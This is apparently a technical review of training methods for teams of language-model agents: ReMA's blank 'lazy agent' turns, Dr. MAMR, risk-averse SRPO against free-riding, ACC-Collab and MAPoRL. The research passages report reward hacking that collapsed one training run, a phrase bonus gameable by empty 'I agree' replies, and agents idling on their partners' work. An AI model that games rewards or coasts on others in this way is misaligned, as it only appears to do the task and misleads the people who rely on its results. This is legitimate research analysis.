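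An agent can still end up idle, for at least four reasons. Its work may be redundant because a partner already finds the answer. Its work may help too little for the gradient to stand out from the noise. A penalty on long messages, or on drift from the original model, may discourage effort. Or the training objective may favour short or empty messages even though the reward does not.

The less the team needs an agent's contribution, the weaker the gradient that trains the agent to contribute. Suppose one agent alone is right half the time, and a second agent that checks its work corrects a third of the errors without changing any correct answers. Checking raises the team's score from 50% to 67%, and it takes about 70 attempts with checking and 70 without for this difference to be twice its standard error. If the first agent is right 90% of the time, equally good checking raises the score only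 to 93.3%, and it takes about 550 attempts of each kind to show the difference as clearly.

### Blank turns in ReMA

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits the work on a maths problem between two agents. A meta-thinking agent plans, monitors progress and revises the strategy, while a reasoning agent works through the detailed steps. In the multi-turn version, they alternate until the meta-thinking agent declares the work finished and the reasoning agent states the answer. Both agents are the same model with different system prompts. They are rewarded mainly for a correct final answer, although each role's reward can also include its own terms, such as one for correct formatting. The agents divide the work rather than debate, but the same credit problem arises because every turn in an attempt gets the same group-relative advantage.

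Wan and colleagues reported that a single-turn version, with a separate copy of the model for each role, beat single-agent reinforcement learning on average. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the multi-turn version and found that the reasoning agent was often a "lazy agent", their term for one that contributes almost nothing.

In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the task is to count the ways of arranging the letters of ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent noticed the repeated L, missed the repeated E, and calculated $7!/2! = 2520$. The reasoning agent left its turn blank. The meta-thinking agent then declared the work finished, and the reasoning agent repeated 2,520. A pair trained with Zhang and colleagues' own method reached the correct answer, $7!/(2! \times 2!) = 1260$, because the meta-thinking agent asked which letters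 repeat and the reasoning agent counted them.

To measure how much a turn influenced the next one, they blocked the model's attention to every token of the earlier turn, in every layer. Attention is the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier text as it writes. They then compared the model's predictions for the next turn with and without the block, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. A small divergence means that the next turn would have been much the same without the earlier one. This measures influence rather than usefulness, since a turn that badly misled the other agent would also score high.

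Zhang and colleagues applied the measure to three versions of a 7-billion-parameter pair. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. After ReMA training, the reasoning agent had much less than the meta-thinking agent. New prompts that discouraged trivial replies narrowed the gap, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than it had before training. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 75.0% before training, 74.4% after it and 75.6% with the new prompts. These scores differ by at most six problems, which could easily be due to chance, so the shift in influence is the stronger finding.

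Besides forbidding blank replies, the new prompts divided the work more clearly. The original prompt for the meta-thinking agent lists planning activities but doesn't tell the agent to leave the calculation to its partner. The revised prompt tells it not to work out the final answer, because a separate reasoning agent will do that. The partial improvement is therefore consistent with redundancy, because under the original prompts one agent could do both jobs, leaving its partner little to add.

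An incentive to exploit a partner cannot explain the blanks, because both roles share one set of weights and, apart from formatting terms, one reward. The KL penalty for moving away from the original model is also an unlikely cause. The reasoning agent contributed in the original model, so the penalty should, if anything, discourage it from producing blanks.

During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. After about 150 steps, the reward dropped to zero. One agent's idleness alone cannot explain the collapse, because a team still solves many problems when one agent does all the work.

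### Does the objective favour short conversations?

Zhang and colleagues trace the blanks to a detail of the training objective. To keep attempts with many turns from dominating, ReMA averages over the $T$ turns of each attempt. If $Z_t$ is the ordinary policy-gradient term for turn $t$ (the advantage times the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over tokens), then the turn contributes

$$g_t = \frac{Z_t}{T} .$$

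The theorem compares two continuations of the same conversation that earn the same reward, a shorter one with $T_S$ turns and a longer one with $T_L$. The shorter one produces the larger update unless the longer one's $Z_t$ is at least $T_L/T_S$ times as large. If a two-turn attempt and a four-turn attempt both succeed with an advantage of +1, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/4 in the long one. Blank replies tend to occur in short conversations, so on this account training reinforces them more strongly.

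For failures, however, the same formula discourages short attempts more than long ones. With an advantage of −1, the short attempt has a weight of −1/2 and the longer one −1/4. Zhang and colleagues claim that a short failure is penalised less, which conflicts with their own theorem.

The effects on successes and failures offset each other. Let the reasoning agent leave a turn blank with probability $q$. A blank leads to an attempt of $T_S$ turns that succeeds with probability $p_S$, and a real reply leads to $T_L$ turns and success with probability $p_L$. Measured from the average success rate, the mean advantage is $(1-q)(p_S - p_L)$ for a blank and $-q(p_S - p_L)$ for a real reply. Dividing each by its number of turns gives an expected gradient on the log-odds of a blank of

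$$q(1-q)(p_S - p_L)\left[\frac{1-q}{T_S} + \frac{q}{T_L}\right].$$

The bracket is always positive, so the direction of the average update depends only on which choice is more accurate. Dividing by $T$ changes how fast the agent learns, but if blanks and real replies succeed equally often, the average update is zero however much their lengths differ. This calculation covers only the turn where the choice occurs and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, so it does not rule out a bias from those. It does show that the theorem alone cannot explain why the reasoning agent began sending blanks. Redundancy fits better, because when blanks don't reduce accuracy, the reward does not discourage them, and noisy updates can lead the agent to choose them.

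Zhang and colleagues also counted turns during the first 20 training steps. Attempts with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than the others, as their explanation predicts. But easy problems would produce the same pattern, because if the meta-thinking agent solves a problem at once, its partner has little to add and the conversation soon ends.

### Paying for influence

Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, drops the division by $T$ and adds two terms to the advantage of each turn:

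$$A_t = \tilde{A} + 0.1\,\tilde{C}_t + 0.1\,\tilde{R}_t .$$

Here $\tilde{A}$ is the usual advantage from the final result, $\tilde{C}_t$ scores the turn's influence, and $\tilde{R}_t$ scores a decision to start again. All three are normalised.

To compute a turn's influence score, the trainer hides the turn and measures how much the log-probability of the next turn changes. It then uses a small embedding model to find turns with nearly the same meaning in other attempts, and averages the change over them. Averaging makes the estimate less dependent on one choice of words and needs no extra sampling. The influence score measures only the effect on the next turn, unlike methods that remove an agent altogether and measure the effect on the final score. As printed, the formula subtracts the log-probability with the turn from the log-probability without it, which gives a negative number when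 the turn makes the next one more likely. A bonus for influence needs the opposite sign, so the printed sign is probably a mistake.

Once both agents contribute, conversations get longer, and the reasoning agent can get stuck on its own earlier mistakes. Dr. MAMR lets the agent discard its previous replies and start again from the accumulated instructions. The restart term gives +1 if hiding the old replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 in the opposite cases. Models rarely restart without being shown how, so Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned theirs on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart.

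The table gives average accuracy over seven maths benchmarks.

| Base model | Untrained pair (%) | ReMA (%) | Single agent, GRPO (%) | Dr. MAMR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 30.6 | 42.6 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| 7B | 50.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| 14B | 55.4 | 57.2 | 58.1 | 62.5 |

ReMA training raised the pair's average score by 12 points for the smallest model and about 2 for the others, but the pair always scored below a single trained agent. Dr. MAMR scored higher than both at every size. Part of its lead may come from the GPT-4o examples, which the two baselines do not seem to have used.

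Zhang and colleagues then removed one component at a time from the 7B system. The full method scored 52.3% on OlympiadBench, compared with 45.3% without the influence bonus, 47.9% with the division by $T$ restored, and 50.6% without restarts. Scores on the other three benchmarks also fell each time, though on AIME24, which has 30 problems, the drops were only one or two problems.

This comparison is fair evidence that the components improve accuracy in combination, but weaker evidence about what causes the blanks, because it reports accuracy, not influence, and includes no run of plain ReMA with only the division by $T$ removed. Zhang and colleagues show that both agents' influence rises during Dr. MAMR training, but that is expected from a method that rewards influence.

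They also tried giving each turn its own credit from a process reward model, which is trained to score the steps of a solution. Training collapsed after about 30 steps. They blame reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. The collapse may instead have come from how the process score was applied, because the equation they print adds it to the probability ratio instead of the advantage. If the code did the same, the ratio would usually be above the clipping range. Clipping would then cancel the updates from better-than-average attempts and keep those from worse ones, which could by itself make training collapse.

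### When effort has a cost

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, study the economic case directly. In their games each agent's utility is a shared reward minus a private cost that depends only on its own action:

$$u_i(a_1, \dots, a_N) = R(a_1, \dots, a_N) - c_i(a_i) .$$

For two agents with the same cost function, they define the degree of free-riding at an equilibrium as the gap between the expected costs that the agents pay:

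$$\delta = \big|\, \mathbb{E}[c(a_1)] - \mathbb{E}[c(a_2)] \,\big| .$$

In their example, two agents can each work or idle. Both receive a reward of 1 if at least one of them works, but working reduces an agent's own payoff by 0.4. An agent that works therefore gets 0.6 whatever its partner does, while an agent that idles gets 1 if its partner works and 0 otherwise. This gives the game two lopsided equilibria, each with one agent working and the other idling.

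Qu and colleagues also add an entropy bonus, with weight $\epsilon$, which makes agents choose somewhat at random while favouring the better option. Solving the equilibrium equations with $\epsilon = 0.2$ gives about 88% effort for the worker and about 20% for the free-rider, so the cost gap is roughly 0.28.

Their proposed cure is to make each agent wary of its partner. Write $x_i$ for agent $i$'s strategy, $x_{-i}$ for its partner's actual strategy and $U_i$ for expected utility. The risk-averse agent maximises

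$$U_i^{\tau}(x_i, x_{-i}) = \min_{p} \left[ U_i(x_i, p) + \frac{1}{\tau}\, \mathrm{KL}(p, x_{-i}) \right],$$

plus the entropy bonus. The minimum stands for an imaginary adversary that replaces the partner's strategy with the most damaging alternative $p$, at a price for departing from what the partner really does. When $\tau$ is near zero the price is prohibitive and the agent takes its partner as it is. When $\tau$ is very large, deviations are almost free and the agent prepares for the worst.

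A free-rider has the most to lose if its partner stops working, so raising $\tau$ makes free-riding less attractive. In the example, Qu and colleagues find that the lopsided equilibria merge into the symmetric one once $\tau$ passes a threshold. Solving the equations numerically gives a threshold of roughly 0.8.

Their theorem extends this to any symmetric two-agent game with a finite number of actions $n$. No equilibrium can have free-riding greater than $\delta$ if

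$$\tau > \frac{2(\epsilon \ln n + \bar{v})(c_{\max} - c_{\min})^2}{\epsilon\, \delta^2},$$

where $\bar{v}$ bounds the spread of possible payoffs, and $c_{\max}$ and $c_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest costs of an action.

The proof compares each agent's objective with what it could secure against the worst possible partner. As $\tau$ grows, the two objectives become nearly the same. The entropy bonus ensures that the worst-case problem has a single best strategy, so both agents end up close to it and therefore close to each other. The bound is loose. It rules out the gap of 0.28 in the example only when $\tau$ reaches about 32, some forty times the level at which the gap actually disappears. The theorem also guarantees only that the agents put in similar effort, so both could still do very little.

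Qu and colleagues train agents this way by turning the imaginary adversary into a real policy. In their algorithm, strategically risk-averse policy optimisation (SRPO), each agent practises with an adversary that stands in for its partner, and updates with PPO. The adversary learns to lower the agent's score, but is penalised with a KL term for moving away from the real partner, which is also still learning. The comparison method is independent PPO, in which each agent trains with its actual partner.

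They first tested it in a small kitchen game. The team earned 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot, while each agent lost 0.2 for every move and 2 for a collision. In all 30 training runs, independent PPO produced one agent that avoided moving and one that did the work. Two idle agents from different runs scored badly when paired. With enough risk aversion, both agents worked, and they scored higher even with their own training partners. This supports the economic explanation, but they don't report the direct test, which would be to remove the movement penalty and see whether the idleness goes away.

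In a second game, Tag, two chasers share a reward for catching a runner, and the description includes no private cost of movement. Even so, independent PPO produced policies that Qu and colleagues describe as similar to free-riding, with agents that did well beside their training partner and badly beside others. Either idleness can arise without a private cost, or the poor scores reflect habits that each pair developed together. Testing agents with different partners isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

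### Risk-averse debaters

Qu and colleagues then trained language models to debate grade-school word problems from GSM8K, with two agents and three rounds per debate. They used four Qwen models, with 0.5, 0.6, 3 and 4 billion parameters, and set $\tau$ to 10. They call the experiment a proof of concept.

One experiment tested how agents cope with unfamiliar partners by pairing models of different sizes that had trained with the same method. A problem counted as solved only if both agents gave the right final answer.

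| Pair | Independent PPO, both right (%) | SRPO, both right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B and 0.6B | 60.5 | 62.2 |
| 0.5B and 3B | 65.1 | 68.6 |
| 0.5B and 4B | 84.6 | 87.3 |
| 0.6B and 3B | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| 0.6B and 4B | 71.1 | 84.8 |
| 3B and 4B | 70.9 | 73.2 |

SRPO did better in every pairing, by nearly 14 points in one and by 1.7 to 4.3 points in the others. Without a measure of the spread across training runs, we can't tell how much of the smaller gains is due to chance.

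In a harsher test, each Qwen agent debated an untuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and only the Qwen agent's answer counted. SRPO raised accuracy from 37.8% to 40.5% for the 0.5B agent, 58.7% to 67.1% for the 0.6B agent, 55.2% to 63.2% for the 3B agent, and 90.1% to 91.7% for the 4B agent.

These figures also show that joint accuracy cannot detect free-riding, because a debater that copies a strong partner scores very well on it. Joint accuracy requires both agents to be right, so the SRPO-trained 0.5B agent must have been right at least 87.3% of the time when paired with the 4B agent. When paired with Llama, it was right 40.5% of the time. Llama's mistakes may have pulled it down, but a model this small is unlikely to solve 87% of the problems alone, so it probably took many of its answers from the larger agent. The same reasoning applies after independent PPO, where the two figures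 are 84.6% and 37.8%.

To separate solo reasoning from coordination, Qu and colleagues tracked accuracy on held-out problems before and after the discussion. The round-1 answers reflect how well an agent reasons alone, and the final answers also reflect how well it uses its partner's messages. SRPO and independent PPO had similar accuracy in round 1, which suggests that the later gains with unfamiliar partners came from how agents handled the discussion. During training, SRPO's accuracy after the discussion was slightly lower, as expected with a training partner that learns to mislead it.

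The similar first answers also count against a free-riding explanation. If independent PPO had trained an agent to leave the problem to its partner, its first answers should have been worse than SRPO's. An agent could still have stopped contributing in rounds 2 and 3, but these results don't show that it did.

The theorem does not help here either, because Qu and colleagues describe no private cost for debating. Without one, the cost gap is zero for every pair, however little one agent contributes. They also set the entropy bonus to zero, while the theorem requires a positive one. The debate experiment supports the claim that practice against a misleading partner makes a debater more reliable when paired with a weak one, but it is not evidence that risk aversion stopped debaters from free-riding.

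### Length penalties and ignored peers

A penalty on message length would supply the missing incentive to stay silent. In the earlier example, once the first agent is right 90% of the time, checking its work adds 0.033 to the team's expected score. If the checker's own reward falls by 0.01 for every 100 tokens it writes, a 400-token check lowers that reward by 0.04, so the checker does better by staying silent even though the team would be right more often with the check. If the same penalty comes out of the shared reward instead, silence is best for the whole team, so the silent agent isn't free-riding. Neither the ReMA study nor the debate experiment reports a length penalty, so neither tests this cause.

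Debaters can also disengage when they don't share a reward. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to revise their answers after reading their peers' answers and stated confidence. Each agent earned a reward for its own correctness and for stating confidence that matched it. During training, the agents stopped responding to the others' reasoning and wrote only a final answer. They couldn't earn reward from a partner's success, so the short answers evidently scored well enough by themselves.

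Zhu and colleagues responded by adding a bonus for phrases that usually mark engagement, such as "I agree" or "but I think". It carried half the weight of a correct answer. They say it helps agents refer to one another, but it would also reward a model that writes "I agree" without having used anything its peer wrote.

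## Scoring a message by the answers it leads to: ACC-Collab

Influence scores and bonuses for phrases like "I agree" reward an agent for engaging with its partner, whether or not the answer improves. A more direct approach is to pause a debate after a message, continue it several times from that point, and count how often it reaches the right answer. Estornell, Ton and colleagues used such counts to train a team of two language models in *ACC-Collab* (2024). They submitted the paper on 30 October 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Another version is titled *ACC-Debate* (2024).

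In round 0, one agent, the actor, answers the question, and the other, the critic, comments on the answer. The critic writes its feedback in words, so it is not a value critic, despite the "actor-critic" label. In each later round, the actor reads the question, its own previous answer and the critic's comment, then writes a new answer. The experiments used five rounds, and only the actor's last answer counted.

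### One objective, trained one agent at a time

Both agents train for the same goal:

$$\max_{\theta_a,\,\theta_c}\ P\big(\mathrm{ans}(z_a^{(T)}) = y^*\big).$$

Here $\theta_a$ and $\theta_c$ are the weights of the actor and the critic, $z_a^{(T)}$ is the actor's message in the last round $T$, and $\mathrm{ans}$ extracts the answer from it. Estornell and colleagues train the critic with the actor held fixed, then train the actor to respond to the fixed critic. They can repeat the cycle, but found that one pass was usually enough.

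Even with a fixed partner, an agent's best message in one round depends on the rounds that follow. Suppose the critic names the right option without giving a reason, and the actor switches to it. The answer stands if the critic's next comment agrees, but the actor may switch back if that comment raises a doubt. The same first comment can therefore lead to a correct or an incorrect final answer.

### The partial trajectory reward

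To score a single message $z^{(t)}$ from round $t$, whichever agent wrote it, Estornell and colleagues define its partial trajectory reward as the probability that the debate ends correctly if it continues from there:

$$r(z^{(t)}) = P\big(\mathrm{ans}(z_a^{(T)}) = y^* \mid q, z^{(t)}\big).$$

When the message is a comment, the condition must also include the answer it responds to, although the notation omits that answer. The condition doesn't need to include earlier messages, because the agents read only the latest answer and comment.

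This is the first term of the advantage. The second term is the same for any two messages written at the same point. It cancels when the trainer compares them, so the method needs no baseline.

Estimating $r$ faithfully would require simulating every remaining round. Estornell and colleagues instead simulate only the next round several times and average the accuracy of the resulting answers. They leave training a model to predict $r$ to future work.

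The shortcut measures accuracy one round ahead, $r_1$, instead of at the end. Suppose a debate ends correctly with probability $a$ if the next answer is right and $b$ if it is wrong, regardless of the comment that led there. Then

$$r = b + (a-b)\,r_1 .$$

If $a > b$, the shortcut ranks comments correctly but exaggerates the differences between them. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, a gap of 0.6 one round ahead shrinks to 0.36 at the end. The ranking can be wrong if some comments produce right answers that the actor later abandons.

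### Steering debates toward and away from the answer

To find good and bad messages, Estornell and colleagues put a target answer in the prompt. The target is the correct answer in one version of the prompt and a wrong one in the other. The critic, for example, has to supply details that support the target. Sampling many messages and comparing their scores would take a lot of computation and yield few good examples on questions the team usually gets wrong.

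For each question, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run an ordinary round of debate.
2. Run the same round again with the correct answer as the target, and once more with a wrong answer as the target.
3. Estimate $r$ for the ordinary message and for the two steered ones.
4. If the message steered toward the right answer scores at least $\varepsilon$ higher than the ordinary one, store the two as a pair, with the steered message preferred.
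5. Otherwise, if the ordinary message scores at least $\varepsilon$ higher than the one steered toward a wrong answer, store those two, with the ordinary message preferred. If neither gap is large enough, store nothing.
6. Continue the debate from the ordinary messages and repeat.

Only the ordinary messages carry over to the next round, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In a five-round debate, four comments can still affect the final answer. Scoring three versions of each comment, with five simulations per version, takes 60 simulated answers. In the branching version of MAGRPO, the computation grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

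### A worked preference pair

In an example from their conference slides, Estornell and colleagues ask how plants might adapt if bee populations continue to decline. The actor chooses option B, that plants will change their flowers so that wind fertilises them. The untrained critic calls this mostly correct, while the trained critic argues against B and for C.

Suppose the trainer is still collecting data on this question. The ordinary comment agrees with B, and the comment steered toward C gives reasons for C. Five simulated answers follow each comment. One of the five is right after the ordinary comment and four of the five are right after the steered one, so the estimates are 0.2 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.3, the gap of 0.6 is large enough to store:

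- **Prompt:** the question and the actor's answer, B, with no target.
- **Preferred message:** the comment arguing for C.
- **Rejected message:** the comment agreeing with B.

The critic then has to learn to write the better comment without being told the answer. Estornell and colleagues train on such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a preferred message $z_+$ and a rejected message $z_-$, its standard loss is

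$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(z_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(z_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_-)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\beta$ is a scale, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the preferred message becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The formula in the paper lacks the logarithms, $\beta$ and the minus sign, but the text calls the method standard DPO, so these are probably slips. An added term directly raises the probability of the preferred message.

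The estimated rewards determine which pairs enter the training data, but DPO uses only which message in each pair ranks higher, so a reward gap of 0.6 counts no more than a gap of 0.3.

### Accuracy

Estornell and colleagues trained Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). They tested the models on yes-no reading comprehension (BoolQ), multiple-choice questions across many subjects (MMLU), mixed reasoning tasks (BBH), science questions (SciQ) and multiple-choice reasoning (ARC).

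Three of the six baselines needed no training: two versions of the debate procedure of Du and colleagues, labelled 2x and 4x (presumably the number of agents), and a debate between agents with different personas. The other three were ordinary supervised fine-tuning; DebateTune, which trains models to argue persuasively; and DebateGPT, which fine-tunes a single model on data from debates. The table gives accuracy after five rounds, in per cent. "Best baseline" is the highest score among the six on that row.

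| Model | Dataset | Untrained debate (4x) | Best baseline | ACC-Collab, one pass | ACC-Collab, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | BoolQ | 81.1 | 81.5 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| | MMLU | 63.5 | 65.4 | 64.4 | 68.3 |
| | BBH | 51.4 | 55.2 | 59.3 | 57.4 |
| | SciQ | 92.3 | 93.2 | 95.2 | 94.8 |
| | ARC | 87.4 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Mistral | BoolQ | 79.8 | 84.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| | MMLU | 56.2 | 59.4 | 61.0 | 67.2 |
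| | BBH | 46.2 | 48.0 | 51.9 | 60.1 |
| | SciQ | 85.6 | 87.1 | 90.2 | 90.5 |
| | ARC | 82.3 | 83.4 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
| Gemma 2 | BoolQ | 75.9 | 81.2 | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| | MMLU | 57.8 | 58.2 | 51.0 | 55.5 |
| | BBH | 44.9 | 49.8 | 51.3 | 47.5 |
| | SciQ | 90.3 | 91.4 | 91.8 | 90.9 |
| | ARC | 84.3 | 85.1 | 85.2 | 84.9 |

One pass beats the best baseline in 13 of the 15 rows, though the leads on ARC for Llama and Gemma are too small to mean much. It clearly fails for Gemma on MMLU, where accuracy is nearly seven points below that of untrained debate. Two passes beat the best baseline in only ten rows, but they produce the largest gains for Mistral.

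### How much comes from the critic

Estornell and colleagues also paired each trained agent with an untrained partner. Averaging their results over the five datasets gives a rough measure of what training each role adds.

| Model | Untrained debate (4x) | Only critic trained | Only actor trained | Both trained, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 75.1 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 79.1 |
| Mistral | 70.0 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 75.0 |
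| Gemma 2 | 70.6 | 71.6 | 72.8 | 72.7 |

With a trained actor, training the critic too adds about half a point of accuracy for Llama, just over a point for Mistral and nothing for Gemma. With a trained critic, training the actor adds about one to two points. The accuracy results don't include an untrained actor paired with an untrained critic, which would be the natural baseline for both comparisons.

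Some of the actor's gain probably has little to do with collaboration. An answer steered toward the right option states that option, so training the actor to prefer it resembles ordinary supervised training on correct answers. On BoolQ, the trained actor was more accurate than the baselines in round 0, before it had read any comment.

The critic's behaviour changed more visibly. Estornell and colleagues found that untrained critics tended to agree with wrong answers, while trained ones disagreed more readily and in more detail. Their ordinary prompt may explain part of the agreement, since in it they asked the critic for extra details the answer "may have missed" but didn't ask it to look for mistakes. Their printed examples all start from wrong answers, so they don't show how often a trained critic disagrees with a right one.

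A reward for right final answers can also reinforce a bad argument. In one example from the paper, the actor had wrongly answered yes to a question about hurricane season. The trained critic argued for no, but it attributed to the actor a claim about spring that the actor hadn't made, and it treated the time when storms peak as evidence of when the season starts. The comment would still have scored well if the actor had changed its answer.

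To check for this more widely, Estornell and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the reasoning in 500 debates from each team that ended in the correct answer. After one pass of training, the trained team scored higher than the untrained team in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, although many differences were within the margin of error. The largest gain was Mistral's on BBH, from 53.8% to 81.8%, while Llama's score on BBH fell from 61.0% to 57.5%. This is some evidence that the method doesn't usually gain accuracy by teaching worse arguments.

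### Sampling error and the threshold

Five simulations per message give only a rough estimate. In the bee example, the gap of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.25. If both comments led to the right answer half the time, the steered comment would still lead by at least 0.6 in 5.5% of comparisons, and by at least 0.2 in 38%. With 20 simulations per comment, the chance of a lead of at least 0.6 falls to about 1 in 11,000.

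Unlike the noise in the ordinary policy gradient, such errors don't cancel out over many samples, because the procedure stores a pair only when the message steered toward the right answer appears better than the ordinary one. When the two messages are equally good, any pair stored by mistake therefore favours the steered one. The model may then learn to copy whatever distinguishes steered messages, such as a more confident tone, even where it doesn't help.

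A high threshold filters out more chance results but also discards real ones. A comment that raises accuracy by five points will rarely pass a threshold of 0.3, even if the critic could make such comments often. The simulation also looks only one round ahead, so a comment gets no credit if it starts a correction that takes the actor two rounds to finish. The pairs that pass therefore come mostly from moments when one message can change the next answer, which may be only a small part of what makes a discussion useful.

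### Data from older agents

The trainer scores comments by how the current actor responds to them, and then trains that actor. The trained actor may respond differently to the same comments. It also writes different answers, so the critic comments on answers unlike those in its training data. A new pass collects fresh data, which begin to go out of date as soon as the weights change. Chen, Sun and colleagues' message-replacement method instead draws its continuations from the current agents and compares each message with the average of the alternatives. Other later methods train critics against fixed first answers.

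The stored messages also come from prompts that contain the answer. A critic can write a convincing case for C when the prompt names C, but may not be able to tell from the question alone that C is right. DPO can make such messages more likely without giving the critic the knowledge needed to find the answer. The critic could then argue confidently for the wrong option on new questions.

### Can alternating updates get stuck?

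Alternating updates, like gradient methods, can settle on a joint policy that neither agent can improve alone. Liu and colleagues note on their slides that such an equilibrium may not be the best one. Suppose the team's accuracy is as follows.

| | Critic only agrees | Critic argues well |
|---|---|---|
| Actor ignores comments | 70% | 70% |
| Actor follows comments | 65% | 80% |

The team starts with an actor that ignores comments and a critic that only agrees. During the critic's training, every comment leads to the same accuracy, so the threshold discards every pair and the critic learns nothing. During the actor's training, the actor still does better by ignoring the comments, so the team's accuracy stays at 70%. Steering the critic toward good arguments doesn't help, because the actor ignores those too.

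The experiments suggest this trap was not common. Untrained actors paired with trained critics beat the 4x version of untrained debate in 13 of 15 cases, so the critics' comments evidently had some influence on the actors' answers.

Accuracy fell between the first pass and the second in six of the 15 rows, including a drop of nearly four points for Gemma on BBH. An exact best response can't lower the team's accuracy, because keeping the old weights is always an option, so the updates are only approximate best responses. Noisy estimates or overfitting could be responsible. Estornell and colleagues use held-out questions to decide whether to run another pass.

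### What later work changed

Estornell and colleagues described their method as the first to train a team of language models jointly for debate. They tested models of at most 8 billion parameters, mainly on question answering, where right and wrong target answers are easy to specify. They left open whether the results would hold for larger models or other tasks.

Later systems have largely replaced the stored preference pairs with reinforcement learning on newly generated conversations, as in MAPoRL and MAGRPO. Liu and colleagues train a centralised value critic much like the learned version of $r$ that Estornell and colleagues left for future work. Researchers have also continued to train separate roles. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MALT, a 2025 system that trains a generator, a verifier and a refiner to work in sequence.

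As of May 2026, *TRACER* (2026), a method for cooperative reasoning between language models, uses MAPoRL and MAGRPO as its multi-agent reinforcement-learning baselines but doesn't include ACC-Collab, so it doesn't show whether the newer methods are more accurate than ACC-Collab on the same models and questions.

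## Rewarding influence and useful revision: MAPoRL

Park and colleagues presented MAPoRL at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2025. The method takes its scores from the debate itself, unlike ACC-Collab, which simulates extra answers for every message it scores. A trained verifier model rates every answer in every turn, and each answer earns credit for its own score and for the scores of the answers that follow it.

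From the second turn on, each agent's prompt contains all the answers so far, including its own. PPO updates all the agents in the same training run, not one at a time.

### What each answer earns

Write $v_{i,t}$ for the verifier's score for agent $i$'s answer in turn $t$, and $\bar v_k$ for the average score of all the agents in turn $k$. With $T$ turns and a discount $\gamma$, the influence-aware reward is the expected value of

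$$R_{i,t} = \frac{1}{\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}}\left( v_{i,t} + \sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\,\bar v_k \right).$$

The fraction in front turns the sum into a weighted average, so the reward stays on the verifier's scale. For example, suppose a debate has two agents, three turns and no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). Agent 1's first answer scores 0.2, and the average scores in the next two turns are 0.7 and 0.9. The reward for that first answer is $(0.2 + 0.7 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6$. The table shows the rest of one such debate.

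| Turn | Agent 1's score | Agent 2's score | Average | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The agents' rewards are aligned but not identical. Both rewards include the same later averages and differ only in the score for each agent's own current answer. That score makes up a third of the reward in the first turn, half in the second and all of it in the third.

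This design leaves out every score that an answer could not have affected. For example, agent 1's answer in turn 2 cannot affect any score from turn 1, or the score of the answer agent 2 is writing at the same time. Including those scores would not change the gradient on average, but it would add noise to each update. In the last turn, no agent reads the answers, so each answer can affect only its own score.

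The formula also gives too much weight to an agent's own current answer, which counts in full in the agent's reward but, with two agents, makes up only half of the team's average score. Suppose an agent's first answer scores 0.3 lower than the alternative but raises the team's average by 0.1 in each of the next two turns. The sum of the team's averages over the three turns rises by $-0.15 + 0.2 = 0.05$, but the agent's reward falls by 0.03, so training would discourage an answer that helps the team.

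The reward also does not single out the final answer. A debate with turn averages of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 ends better than one that stays at 0.8, but its overall mean is lower. If only the last vote matters to the user, a reward that counts every turn can favour the debate that ends worse.

### Influence, or only what came next?

The formula doesn't account for whether the later answers improved because of the earlier one. In the example, agent 2 may have had a good solution from the start, and agent 1 may have adopted it. Agent 1's first answer still earns 0.6, and $(0.7 + 0.9)/3 = 0.53$ of that comes from later turns.

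The baseline has to separate an answer's effect on later scores from the scores that would have followed anyway. Suppose the later averages are 0.7 and 0.9 whatever agent 1 writes first, and its first answers to this question score 0.5 on average. Its expected reward is then $(0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9)/3 = 0.7$, so the answer that earned 0.6 has an advantage of −0.1. The later scores cancel when the baseline is subtracted, so the negative advantage comes entirely from the weak first answer.

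MAPoRL assigns credit with a value critic. The verifier-based reward arrives at the last token of an answer, and every token carries a penalty for moving away from the original model. The critic predicts the remaining reward from the question, all earlier answers and the tokens written so far. PPO computes each token's advantage from successive changes in that prediction, using generalised advantage estimation. Each agent has its own critic for each turn, but keeping the critics separate loses little information because every agent reads the whole transcript. With an accurate critic, the average update reflects an answer's causal effect, as it does for any policy gradient, but individual updates are still noisy because they depend on what the peers happened to write.

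### Why train the agents together?

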